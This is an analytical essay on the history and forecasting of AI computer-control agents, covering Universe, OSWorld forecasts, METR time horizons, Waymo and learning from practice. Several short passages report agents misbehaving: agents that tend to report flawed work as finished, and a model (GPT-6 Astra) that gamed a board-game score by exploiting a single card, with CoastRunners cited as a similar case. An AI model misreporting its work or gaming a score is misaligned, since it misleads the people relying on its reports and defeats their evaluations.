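Language models come with knowledge of what people want from software, but a computer-control agent also has to see the screen. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, separated these two abilities in an agent for simulated Chinese phone apps. A language model with 8 billion parameters chose the actions without seeing the screen. It worked from a list of the visible elements, with their names, states and positions, which a smaller vision model produced from a screenshot.

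The language model practised only with correct lists taken from the apps, because an attempt using screenshots needed about seven times as much processor time. It then completed 87.5% of new versions of the practised tasks when it had the correct list, but only 43.0% when the list came from the image model. The tasks and the language model were the same in both cases, so the entire drop came from reading the screen.

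Xu and Wang had about 2,000 screenshots to use in closing this gap. Training the language model on the image model's faulty lists for those screenshots produced a success rate of 55.6%, compared with 80.9% when they used the screenshots to train the image model instead. The image model tended to repeat its mistakes, which helps explain why correcting it worked so well. Of the elements it misread in one attempt, it misread 73.2% again in another, compared with the 30.9% expected if its errors were independent.

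The gap is as large as it is partly because Xu and Wang deliberately chose a low-compute image model that would leave room for improvement. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can learn what to do from text alone and still fail because it can't read the screen. This is probably why GPT-4o completed so few office software tasks in 2024, even though it already knew a great deal about the software. Language pretraining was an important part of what the 2017 agents lacked, but developers also had to add visual training.

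Pretraining didn't guarantee that skills would transfer, either. Xu and Wang's agents practised 29 kinds of task but mostly failed on new kinds, even with a correct list of elements. Training the image model also made no measurable difference to its success in apps left out of the training, although the trained model made fewer reading errors there. An agent seems to need varied practice as well as pretraining, which supports OpenAI's original reason for putting so many environments in Universe.

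### What OpenAI could have built in 2017

A much better agent for small web pages was almost certainly possible. Liu and colleagues built one within a year, using ten demonstrations per task. DeepMind's approach would have taken more effort, but its 6,300 hours of recordings would have cost only about $126,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. OpenAI was already compiling demonstrations for Universe. DeepMind's network was newer than the 2017 agent's, so more recordings might not have brought that agent up to the human average.

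OpenAI could also have done some pretraining in 2017. Web pages and their code were freely available, so it could have trained a network to read screenshots, as Pix2Act's developers later did. In 2018, *Behavior Cloning from Observation* described the basic idea of labelling video automatically, and Standard Intelligence cites the paper as a forerunner of its own method. An agent built this way might have had some success on unfamiliar pages, but probably not much, since Pix2Act scored only 28.3 out of 100 on such tasks in 2023.

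OpenAI could perhaps also have built the language model sooner. According to TeamDay, Schulman thinks that with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He cites nanoGPT, a small program for training language models that one person wrote and that runs on one machine. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a machine today is much faster than one from 2018, and the programmer already knew which design would work.

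Even if Schulman is right, GPT-3.5 would not have been enough. Synapse used it and got only about 27% of steps right on recordings of real websites. GPT-3.5 also couldn't see a screen. A little over three years passed between its public success in late 2022 and the first general model to pass the human score on OSWorld. If the same interval had followed a GPT-3.5 built in 2018 or 2019, agents would have reached that level in about 2022. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the necessary computing power would also have arrived earlier.

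In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Karpathy that the early attempts came too soon, but adds that focused effort can achieve a lot before it stalls. He gives Atari and Universe as examples. The work that followed World of Bits is a better example than Universe, since it produced agents that could fill in a copy of a real airline's form. That would have been useful in 2017, but it was still far from an agent that could operate any program.

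### Why the ingredients are hard to separate

How much an ingredient appears to help depends on what the agent already has. On the small pages, pretraining raised Pix2Act's score after cloning by about 49 points. After practice, however, Pix2Act scored no higher than DeepMind's agent, which had no pretraining, so comparing only the finished agents would show no benefit from pretraining.

The value of practice is just as uncertain. On the same tasks, practice added 30 points to Pix2Act's score and 58 to the score of DeepMind's agent. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepMind's agent also used the DOM and the two groups used different methods of practice. But it shows how researchers whose agents reach the same score can reasonably disagree about the cause, with one crediting pretraining and another crediting demonstrations plus practice.

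A proper test would train agents with every combination of ingredients. Five ingredients, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and the published experiments cover only a few, mostly on small pages. Nobody has a strong reason to test the rest, because a company that can afford to train a leading agent wants the best one it can get, and leaving out pretraining would waste most of the money.

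Recent research also tends to add new ingredients to old ones. *D2E* (2025) labels gameplay videos with key presses and mouse movements, much as OpenAI did for Minecraft, but its labelling model was built on a model already trained on text and images. The game-playing agent in *ZETA* (2026) also began with a network pretrained on text and images, then learned to predict a player's actions. If agents like these do well, we can't tell from their results how much is due to video and how much to language.

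### Ranking the causes

The main reason nobody could build a general agent in 2017 was most likely the lack of pretraining (perhaps 85% probability). Pretraining made the largest difference in the two experiments that compared agents with and without it, and it is the only ingredient shown to help much on tasks left out of training. Karpathy also made this argument before the later agents confirmed it.

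Computing power is about 70% likely to be the second most important missing ingredient. It mainly helped by making large-scale pretraining possible, and then by letting agents practice on thousands of virtual machines. Someone who counts the computation used in pretraining as part of computing power could reasonably rank Chu's explanation first, and no existing experiment would prove them wrong.

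Too few demonstrations and poor search come next. They were probably the main problem on the small pages, where fixing them was enough, but they matter less for a general agent, which can't have demonstrations of every task it will meet. Infrastructure problems come last. They slowed OpenAI down and worsened Universe's results, but given how agents performed on Sonic, even a perfect Universe is about 90% likely to have failed to produce a general agent.

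Whether the pretraining has to include language is much less certain. There is around a 65% chance that an agent that takes open-ended requests needs to learn from a great deal of text, but it might get that text from transcripts and screen recordings instead of starting from a finished language model. Standard Intelligence could test this by training FDM-1 with and without its transcripts and running both versions on OSWorld.

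## Forecasts of computer use compared with what happened

OpenAI launched Universe without setting a date for its goal. "An AI should be able to solve any problem you throw at it," Sutskever told Wired in December 2016. Wired's reporter thought that if this ever came about, "it won't happen for a very long time". Sutskever answered that AI systems already routinely did things that had seemed just as ambitious a few years earlier.

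Nobody can score either view, because neither man gave a date or a test. If the test is the students' score on OSWorld, a general model took a little over nine years to pass it, but agents still fail a test that requires them to solve every problem.

In the same article, Sutskever said OpenAI was already building agents that could carry some learning from one driving game to another, but the launch post contained no such result. Karpathy, who led the work on browser tasks, doubted in the article that games would be much use in building AI for the real world. His doubt has held up fairly well, since the agents that now use office software were developed from language models. In 2022 he correctly forecast that starting from a language model would make computer control tractable, but he still thought working from pixels was impractical, and an agent that worked that way was publicly released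 two years later.

### One question about OSWorld

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that the website ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with 421 respondents. One question was "What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?" The best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the results, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected fast progress.

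Two public sites, Metaculus (2024) and Manifold, ran the same question under the same title. Metaculus collects and combines individual forecasts. Manifold runs prediction markets, where traders buy shares in the outcomes they think likely, so the share prices serve as probabilities.

The AI Futures Project made a fourth forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published on 3 April 2025. In a footnote about the computer-using assistants of mid-2025, the group forecast that "they score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks". A co-author later explained that "mid 2025" meant the end of August.

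| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to January 2025 | AI Digest's respondents, median | 60% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| February 2025 | Manifold, cash-prize version | About 74% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | About 1 point too high |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | 65% at the end of August 2025 | 60.76% | 4.2 points too high |
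| June 2025 | Metaculus, median | 72.3% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | 0.3 points too low |

The Manifold figure of about 74% is an estimate of the median of the market's distribution when its cash-prize version closed on 12 February 2025. Traders gave a 24% chance to a score of 80–90%, 21% to 70–80% and 18% to 60–70%, with the rest spread over higher and lower ranges.

AI Digest's respondents expected the best score to rise by 35.5 points over the year, about three-quarters of the actual rise of 48.1 points. Timing probably explains much of the 12.6-point error. OpenAI released Operator, which scored 38.1%, a few days after the survey closed, so later forecasters started from a figure 13.6 points higher than the respondents had.

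The two smallest errors came from very small groups. Metaculus had 11 forecasters in June, and Manifold's cash-prize market was tiny. The Metaculus forecast was still bold, since the best score in mid-July was only 45.2% and its forecasters expected a rise of 27 points in less than half a year. Together they gave a 50% chance that the score would fall between 62.9% and 82.3%, which suggests that landing within a third of a point of the result was partly luck.

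AI Digest's respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI reports that 85.8% of the 127 usable ranges for OSWorld contained it, so the respondents were, if anything, slightly too cautious. But Epoch AI may have calculated that share before it corrected the year's best score, which its article first gave as 66.3%.

Optimistic forecasters thought of OSWorld as a set of engineering problems that more work would solve. Pessimists thought it required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. If so, some pessimists may have been right that agents saw poorly but wrong about the score.

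### What counted as the best score

The outcome is less certain than the figure of 72.6% suggests. The survey's error would be only 6.3 points using Epoch AI's first figure, but 16.3 points using the 76.26% that TheAGI Company reported for OSAgent in October.

AI Digest had tried to prevent such arguments with rules, which Manifold's page reproduces. An agent could not make several attempts and use the benchmark's checker to pick the best one, because the human testers had no such help. It also could not spend more on computing than a person would be paid for the task, which is about $1 for a two-minute task at an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

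Manifold's traders still disagreed. One top entry explored ten possible courses of action for each task. A trader argued that this was allowed because the agent committed to one without learning from the checker which was correct.

XLANG Lab's repairs to the benchmark in July 2025 caused a bigger argument. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and was in charge of resolving the survey, initially said he would estimate the score on the original version. By the end of the year hardly anyone was still running that version, and the survey was resolved using the repaired one.

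After the repairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to about 36%, while Operator's fell from 38% to about 31%, so the repairs did not simply make the benchmark easier. Epoch AI found that a further 10% of task instructions had changed since then, which makes scores from different months harder to compare. A forecaster who missed by four or five points could have judged the agents correctly and missed only because the benchmark changed.

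### Was *AI 2027* late?

Two early checks of *AI 2027* reached opposite conclusions less than three months apart. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found in mid-July that the best score was 20 points below the forecast. It suggested that the scenario's benchmark scores might take six months to arrive instead of about three, and that self-improving AI might slip from 2027 to 2029.

In early October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) declared the forecasts for August "substantially vindicated". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about 62% on 29 September, and Simular's Agent S3 reached 70% on 3 October. Agent S3 passed the 65% mark exactly six months after the scenario came out, as the July author had suggested might happen. This was about five weeks late if the deadline was the end of August.

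Both authors assessed the same forecast correctly at the time. Between their assessments, the best score rose by 25 points in less than three months, so a check in any single month could have been badly misleading. A commenter on the October post objected that the new scores came from the repaired benchmark, and estimated that the best agent would have scored only about 56% on the original tasks. If so, the forecast clearly missed, although the estimate is based on a single agent's results.

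Another commenter, writing in July, expected OSWorld scores to level off at around 70% because so many tasks depended on websites that change. That forecast was based on faults in the benchmark, many of which XLANG Lab soon fixed. The best verified score passed 90% a year later.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on all the scenario's numerical measures combined was about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by members of the same group, put the figure at 70–90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second omits the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including OSWorld. Neither shows how well the scenario predicted computer use, since the first also covers unrelated matters such as company valuations and the size of training runs, and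 the second leaves out the OSWorld forecast.

On OSWorld alone, the scenario did better than its overall grade. It predicted the score by the end of August, 150 days after publication. Reaching that score took 183 days, so progress ran at 82% of the predicted pace. The scenario did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, where it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated software repair. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Computer use beat expectations that year, while coding fell short of them on this measure.

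### How far computer use trails software work

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, compares different kinds of work by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes or in three hours.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

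The 50-fold gap is consistent with the two-year lag. Closing it takes about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling.

METR's method assumes that an agent's chance p of completing a task falls with the task's length t according to

p / (1 − p) = e^(β · log₂(h / t)),

where h is the horizon and β sets how quickly longer tasks become harder. When t equals h, the two outcomes are equally likely. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it could not measure β and borrowed a value of 0.6 from its own software tasks. With that value, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

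The same formula gives a rough update for 2026. OSWorld tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds, according to the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* METR divides human times by the human success rate, which raises the figure to about 155 seconds. The estimates below assume that every task in a benchmark has the typical length, which is 96 minutes for OSWorld 2.0.

| Agent | Benchmark | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
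|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | OSWorld | 38.1% | 1.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | OSWorld | 66.3% | 5.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | OSWorld | 83.4% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.43% | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.33% | 74 minutes |

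The two estimates for Opus 4.8 are surprisingly close, given that one benchmark's tasks take people about 50 times as long as the other's. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the longer tasks are also harder in other ways. From Operator to Opus 4.8, the horizon on OSWorld grew about 11-fold in 16 months, doubling every 4.6 months. That rate is within the range METR found for software and reasoning.

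METR's two-year lag between software and computer use has held up so far. The best software horizon was about 100 minutes in March 2025, so computer use should reach 100 minutes around March 2027. Extrapolating from Opus 4.8 at the same rate gives April 2027. The higher of Opus 5's two entries is ahead of that schedule, but the entries differ by 13 points, so it is very uncertain whether Opus 5 is really ahead.

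METR (2026) repeated the estimate of a 40- to 100-fold gap in January, citing poor perception as one cause. Opus 4.5's results can be used to check it. METR put the model's software horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about 51 times the estimate from OSWorld. But METR's error bars for the software figure run from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 200. METR also says that software horizons grew roughly sixfold in the nine months before its January note, doubling every three and a half months. Computer use may therefore be staying two years behind software while the gap between their current horizons widens.

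All of these figures warrant caution. OSWorld was METR's only benchmark for computer use from images, and METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every field. The cause of the gap is unclear. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better training could fix. But agents had similarly short time horizons on WebArena, where they could read the page's code and had less need to click accurately.

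METR also predicted that in fields where AI could replace only seconds or minutes of human work in 2025, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. Computer use is on course for this, but most of that period is still to come.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that people should talk about the decade of agents instead of "the year of agents". He meant agents that a company could treat like employees or interns. He said current agents couldn't do that job because they lacked intelligence, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, didn't remember what people told them, and "can't do computer use". He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve, based on his experience of how long such problems usually take, but gave no test for when they would be solved.

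Karpathy's remark about computer use was already too strong for short tasks. Agent S3 had scored 70% on OSWorld two weeks before the interview came out, just short of the students' score. Four months later a general model passed the students' score, and by December 2026 three models scored 98% on office tasks using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. As a claim about whether agents can operate ordinary software, the remark was out of date within months. But Karpathy may have meant dependable computer use during a real job, in which case the remark belongs with the rest of his forecast.

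The forecast about employee-like agents is still unresolved. The best agent fully completes fewer than half the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Agents also tend to report flawed work as finished, which would be a serious fault in an employee. None of the desktop benchmarks measures whether an agent remembers what its manager explained months earlier.

His case is strongest on reliability. METR points out that some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. In METR's formula, with β at 0.6, the task length for 98% success is about a ninetieth of the horizon, or about 13 seconds for a 20-minute horizon. METR warns that its data can't support estimates at such high reliability, so the 13 seconds is only an illustration. Still, an agent with a long horizon can be too unreliable for work that nobody checks.

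The trend points to an earlier date than Karpathy's. If the horizon for computer use keeps doubling every 4.6 months from 20 minutes in May 2026, it reaches an eight-hour day in early 2028 and a 40-hour week around the end of that year. METR's own straight-line projection for software reaches a month of work in 2030. Karpathy's decade can be right only if the trend slows a lot or the horizon fails to measure most of what makes an employee useful. The second is quite possible. METR notes that its software tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

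A decade is probably too long. There is perhaps a 75% chance that before October 2035 companies will trust agents to do a week of ordinary office work with as much supervision as a new employee gets. Only 14 months of the decade have passed, so the results from 2026 can't show whether a decade is too long.

### Benchmark scores and practical use

Forecasters of computer use erred in both directions. Karpathy was too pessimistic about pixels in 2022 and about computer use in 2025, and AI Digest's respondents expected too little of 2025. OpenAI hoped for too much in 2016, and the AI Futures Project expected slightly too much of 2025. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

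The record is too limited to show a general bias in forecasts of computer use. All the numerical forecasts here concern one benchmark in one year, so they are several guesses about a single event. If Simular and Anthropic had released their agents a few months later, nearly all of those forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

Evidence on practical use is even thinner. *AI 2027* predicted that the assistants of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage". In its February grading, the AI Futures Project judged this correct, with ChatGPT agent as its example. This supports the scenario, but the group was grading its own forecast and had not specified how many users would count as widespread.

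Revenue is the only practical measure for which AI Digest's respondents gave a numerical forecast. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% ranges contained the right answer, compared with 85.8% for OSWorld. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that if the more optimistic respondents, who tripled the starting figure, had tripled an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion instead, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

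These forecasters therefore predicted benchmark scores more accurately than revenue, which they underestimated. But revenue includes sales of chatbots and coding tools, so it provides almost no evidence of how many people let an agent operate their computer.

Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 come closer to practical computer use. She was about 80% confident that an AI system could organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests, which involves finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. She was about equally confident that no system could organise a typical wedding for 100 guests, which also involves negotiating with caterers and photographers and maintaining a seating plan.

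Both events require an agent to notice replies that arrive over days or weeks and adjust its plans, and agents often fail at this in OSWorld 2.0. The wedding has more guests, more suppliers and more money at stake if the agent misses a reply. Cotra set no formal test for either forecast and planned to rely partly on the judgment of friends who know the current systems well. Both forecasts run until 31 December 2026.

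## What a failed first attempt tells a forecaster

OpenAI gave up on Universe in 2018, and general models passed the human score on OSWorld in 2026. That history suggests an argument about other agent projects that have failed:

1. An attempt failed because it lacked a prerequisite.
2. The prerequisite later arrived for other reasons.
3. Developers then reached the goal quickly.
4. Other failed agent projects may therefore return just as suddenly.

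The lack of pretraining was most likely the main reason nobody could build a general agent in 2017. But whether something is a prerequisite depends on how ambitious the goal is, and agents could handle many small web pages with just a better search method. A forecaster who concluded from the low scores of 2017 that agents needed pretraining to handle such pages would have been wrong about many of them within a year.

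Pretraining came about mostly for other reasons. Companies wanted language models that could write, translate and program, and would have built them without any interest in computer control. But those models couldn't use a screen well, and teams that wanted computer use spent years teaching them to read pages and place a cursor. Reviving a failed project also takes people willing to try again. If those teams had lost interest after Universe, the goal might have stayed out of reach for several more years.

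How quickly a general model reached the human score on OSWorld depends on where we start counting. One passed it more than four years after WebGPT, a little over three years after GPT-3.5's public success, and 16 months after Anthropic's first public test of computer use. Zvi thinks abilities tend to come quickly once the groundwork exists, without much extra work. Agents did become able to do short desktop tasks quickly, but this took a lot of extra work. Nobody has yet reached OpenAI's original goal of an agent that can solve any problem.

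The premises therefore hold fairly well for short desktop tasks. The conclusion, that other projects *may* return, is also modest. It depends on a failure being weak evidence that a goal is out of reach, and a small calculation shows how weak that evidence can be.

### How far one failure should move the odds

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a goal is reachable within ten years. An early attempt would fail 95% of the time even if the goal is reachable later, and always if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a failure are

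odds before × P(failure | reachable) / P(failure | not reachable) = 1 × 0.95 / 1 = 0.95.

That is a probability of 0.95/1.95, or 48.7%, down from 50%. The failure barely changes the estimate because the forecaster expected it either way.

A failure is more informative if the attempt had a good chance of working. If the attempt would have succeeded half the time with a reachable goal, the same calculation puts the chance that the goal is reachable at 33%. Gym Retro's failure was this kind of evidence against the theory that slow and unreliable environments had been the main obstacle, because Gym Retro would have had a good chance of working if the theory were true.

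Failure also says more about the next year or two than about the next ten. To see this, split the possibilities three ways.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that the attempt fails | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are enough | 20% | 30% | 7% |
| Something is missing but arrives within ten years | 40% | 100% | 46.5% |
| The goal stays out of reach for ten years | 40% | 100% | 46.5% |

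After the failure, the chance that existing methods are enough falls by almost two-thirds. The other two possibilities are still equally likely, so the forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them, such as progress in whatever is missing.

Repeated failures count as separate evidence only if they are independent. In the first example, ten independent failures would lower the probability to 37%. But ten teams that all lack a pretrained model will fail for the same reason, so a forecaster learns little more from all ten than from one.

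An occasional success can easily outweigh all this. If a later system completes a few unfamiliar tasks, and that result is three times as likely when the goal is reachable within ten years as when it isn't, the odds that the goal is reachable in that time rise from 0.95 to 2.85, a probability of 74%.

### The projects nobody remembers

The calculation started from even odds, but the history of computer-control agents is a poor guide to the right starting odds because people write about the failed projects that came back. If teams abandon 20 projects and only two of those projects return, someone who reads the two histories will think that returns are normal, although the true rate is 10%. A fair estimate would need a list of abandoned projects drawn up before anyone knew which would return.

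Memory can mislead in the other direction too. Karpathy told Patel that in 15 years he had "many, many times" heard very reputable people predict faster progress than followed. He may well be right, but he was also relying on the cases he remembered.

Prerequisites are also much easier to name afterwards. When OpenAI retired Universe, it blamed the environments. A forecaster who trusted that diagnosis would have tracked the speed of game emulators and expected a general agent soon after Gym Retro. Karpathy's correct diagnosis in 2022 partly answers this objection, but language models were already impressive by then, so they were an easier guess than they would have been in 2018.

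Finally, this is only one case. Suppose we start by treating every possible rate of quick return, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After one quick return, the rate has a 90% chance of being between 22% and 97%. After one quick case and one slow one, the 90% range is 14% to 86%. These ranges don't correct for the way we chose the cases, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why driverless cars took longer

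Driverless cars are an example of slow progress after early success. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that a truck built at Carnegie Mellon University could drive itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

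He now explains the delay by a gap between demonstration and product, which is widest where mistakes are costly. A system that works 90% of the time has its first "nine". Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from there to 99.9%. He calls this a "march of nines". In symbols, a system with k nines fails with probability

10⁻ᵏ,

and the total work is proportional to k. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

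Computer-control agents have improved at a similar rate on OSWorld. The best agent's failure rate fell from 61.9% in January 2025 to 9.8% in August 2026. That 6.3-fold drop in 19 months is 0.8 of a nine, or about two years per nine. At that pace, agents would succeed on 99.9% of two-minute tasks in 2030. The match with Tesla may be a coincidence, since Karpathy's figure is a guess and XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark partway through. Some of the remaining failures may also come from faults in the tasks, which better agents can't fix.

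Twelve years after Karpathy's perfect drive, Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The company calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

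In November, however, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The state's motor vehicle department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

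People also still help the cars. Hubbard (2026) analysed Waymo's third-quarter filings in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides. They stopped for help once every 206 miles but had a collision, however minor, only once every 166,000 miles. The system's measured reliability differs by a factor of about 800 depending on whether a call for help counts as a failure.

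Patel suggested that office agents should spread faster than self-driving cars because language models already have some common sense about unfamiliar situations, and because running another copy of a program costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software is vastly easier to change than anything physical. But he doubted that models start with as much common sense as Patel thought, and pointed out that driving is a single task while software engineering covers many. He also argued that a software mistake can do enormous damage, for example by leaking the personal data of millions of people. How far the comparison with cars holds probably depends on the work. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be useful for drafting spreadsheets that someone will check, but not for paying invoices unsupervised.

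The cars also started further ahead. In 2014 they could already complete a drive, and the years since have gone into making drives dependable in more places. The agents in Universe could do hardly any office work. Pretraining helped computer-control agents go quickly from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding on short tasks. They now have to become dependable, which is the part that took the cars so long.

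### Rules for forecasting agents

A forecaster should ask whether the current system ever succeeds at the task. Reinforcement learning needs successes to build on, but a few can be enough, as in the 2018 workflow experiment, and progress can then be fast. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) found that general models went from barely beating this strategy card game to winning over 90% of the time at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this took six months. The best models won at most 20% of the time at the hardest setting, but by this rule they should soon win reliably there too.

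The drive around Palo Alto shows the limit of this rule, because one successful demonstration shows that a task is possible but not how long it will take to make the system dependable. Forecasters need a success rate over many attempts, on tasks the developer did not choose. Even then, a rate of zero is only weak evidence of a long wait, as the Bayesian example showed.

Whether anyone can easily grade success also matters, because the agents' gains from practice on virtual machines all depended on grading. But an easily computed score can be the wrong one, as in CoastRunners. A more recent example is Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists one researcher's work, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI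 has since banned the card. Easy grading also mainly helps developers, who can use the scores to retrain a model. It may not help an agent that has to learn on its own while it works.

Progress in the prerequisite deserves as much attention as progress in the agent. Little in the 2022 scores of computer-control agents suggested that a general agent was close, and Karpathy forecast better by looking at language models. This approach can fail, as OpenAI's mistake in 2018 shows, so it's safer to follow several possible prerequisites. Experiments that add or remove one of them, such as the 2023 test of Pix2Act with and without pretraining, are especially useful.

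Scores, reliability and adoption need separate forecasts, because a single forecast of "progress" can't cover all three. In California, Waymo's driverless cars had their busiest month ever in September, and their collisions per mile that quarter were the lowest in the seven quarters Hubbard could compare. But in November, Waymo lost permission to use the state's freeways.

Office work shows the same split. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and had concluded that the models couldn't yet do the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six newer models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them led its index of general ability. The drawback of separate forecasts is that some are hard to check,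 especially those about adoption.

### Learning on the job

Until recently, there was little sign that AI agents could get better at a job by doing it, as new employees do. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that three leading models played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of the games would count, but their scores did not improve. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. An experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

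That result was out of date within months. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a benchmark that lets agents learn from an environment over long runs, also found that learning speed doubled about every three months from one generation of models to the next. At that rate, learning speed would increase 16-fold in a year.

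Playing ten games still requires much less than doing a job. The lessons fit into a set of notes, the rules never change, and every game ends with a score. An employee may get one vague comment from a manager in March and need to remember it in October.

Researchers disagree about what is missing. Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Zvi doubts that continual learning is a separate barrier. He thinks developers could get much of the benefit by giving a model its past experience as input, and that the real difference between models and people is how many examples they need to learn. A forecaster should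 therefore follow both continual training and long-term memory.

| Question | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ever succeed? | By the end of 2027, leading models will learn as much as people do from ten games of a new, obscure board game (80% likely). | The gains don't carry over when testers change the game. |
| Is grading cheap? | Agents will learn sooner in jobs with quick, clear results than in jobs where feedback is rare or vague. | They learn equally fast in both. |
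| Is the prerequisite improving? | Agents will keep what they learn for months only after clear progress in continual training or long-term memory. | They manage it without progress in either. |
| Do scores, reliability and adoption differ? | Models will match people on learning benchmarks at least a year before most companies trust agents to learn a job without close review. | Companies extend that trust within a few months. |

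The prediction about board games is the easiest to test, and it may come true much earlier than 2027. That would still be weak evidence about jobs, because developers could train their models on many similar games.

### Work that lasts for days

Agents sometimes succeed at very long work, at least in software. If METR's software horizon has kept doubling every three and a half months since Claude Opus 4.5, it is now about 56 hours. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development on its models. The company says Claude leads when it can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

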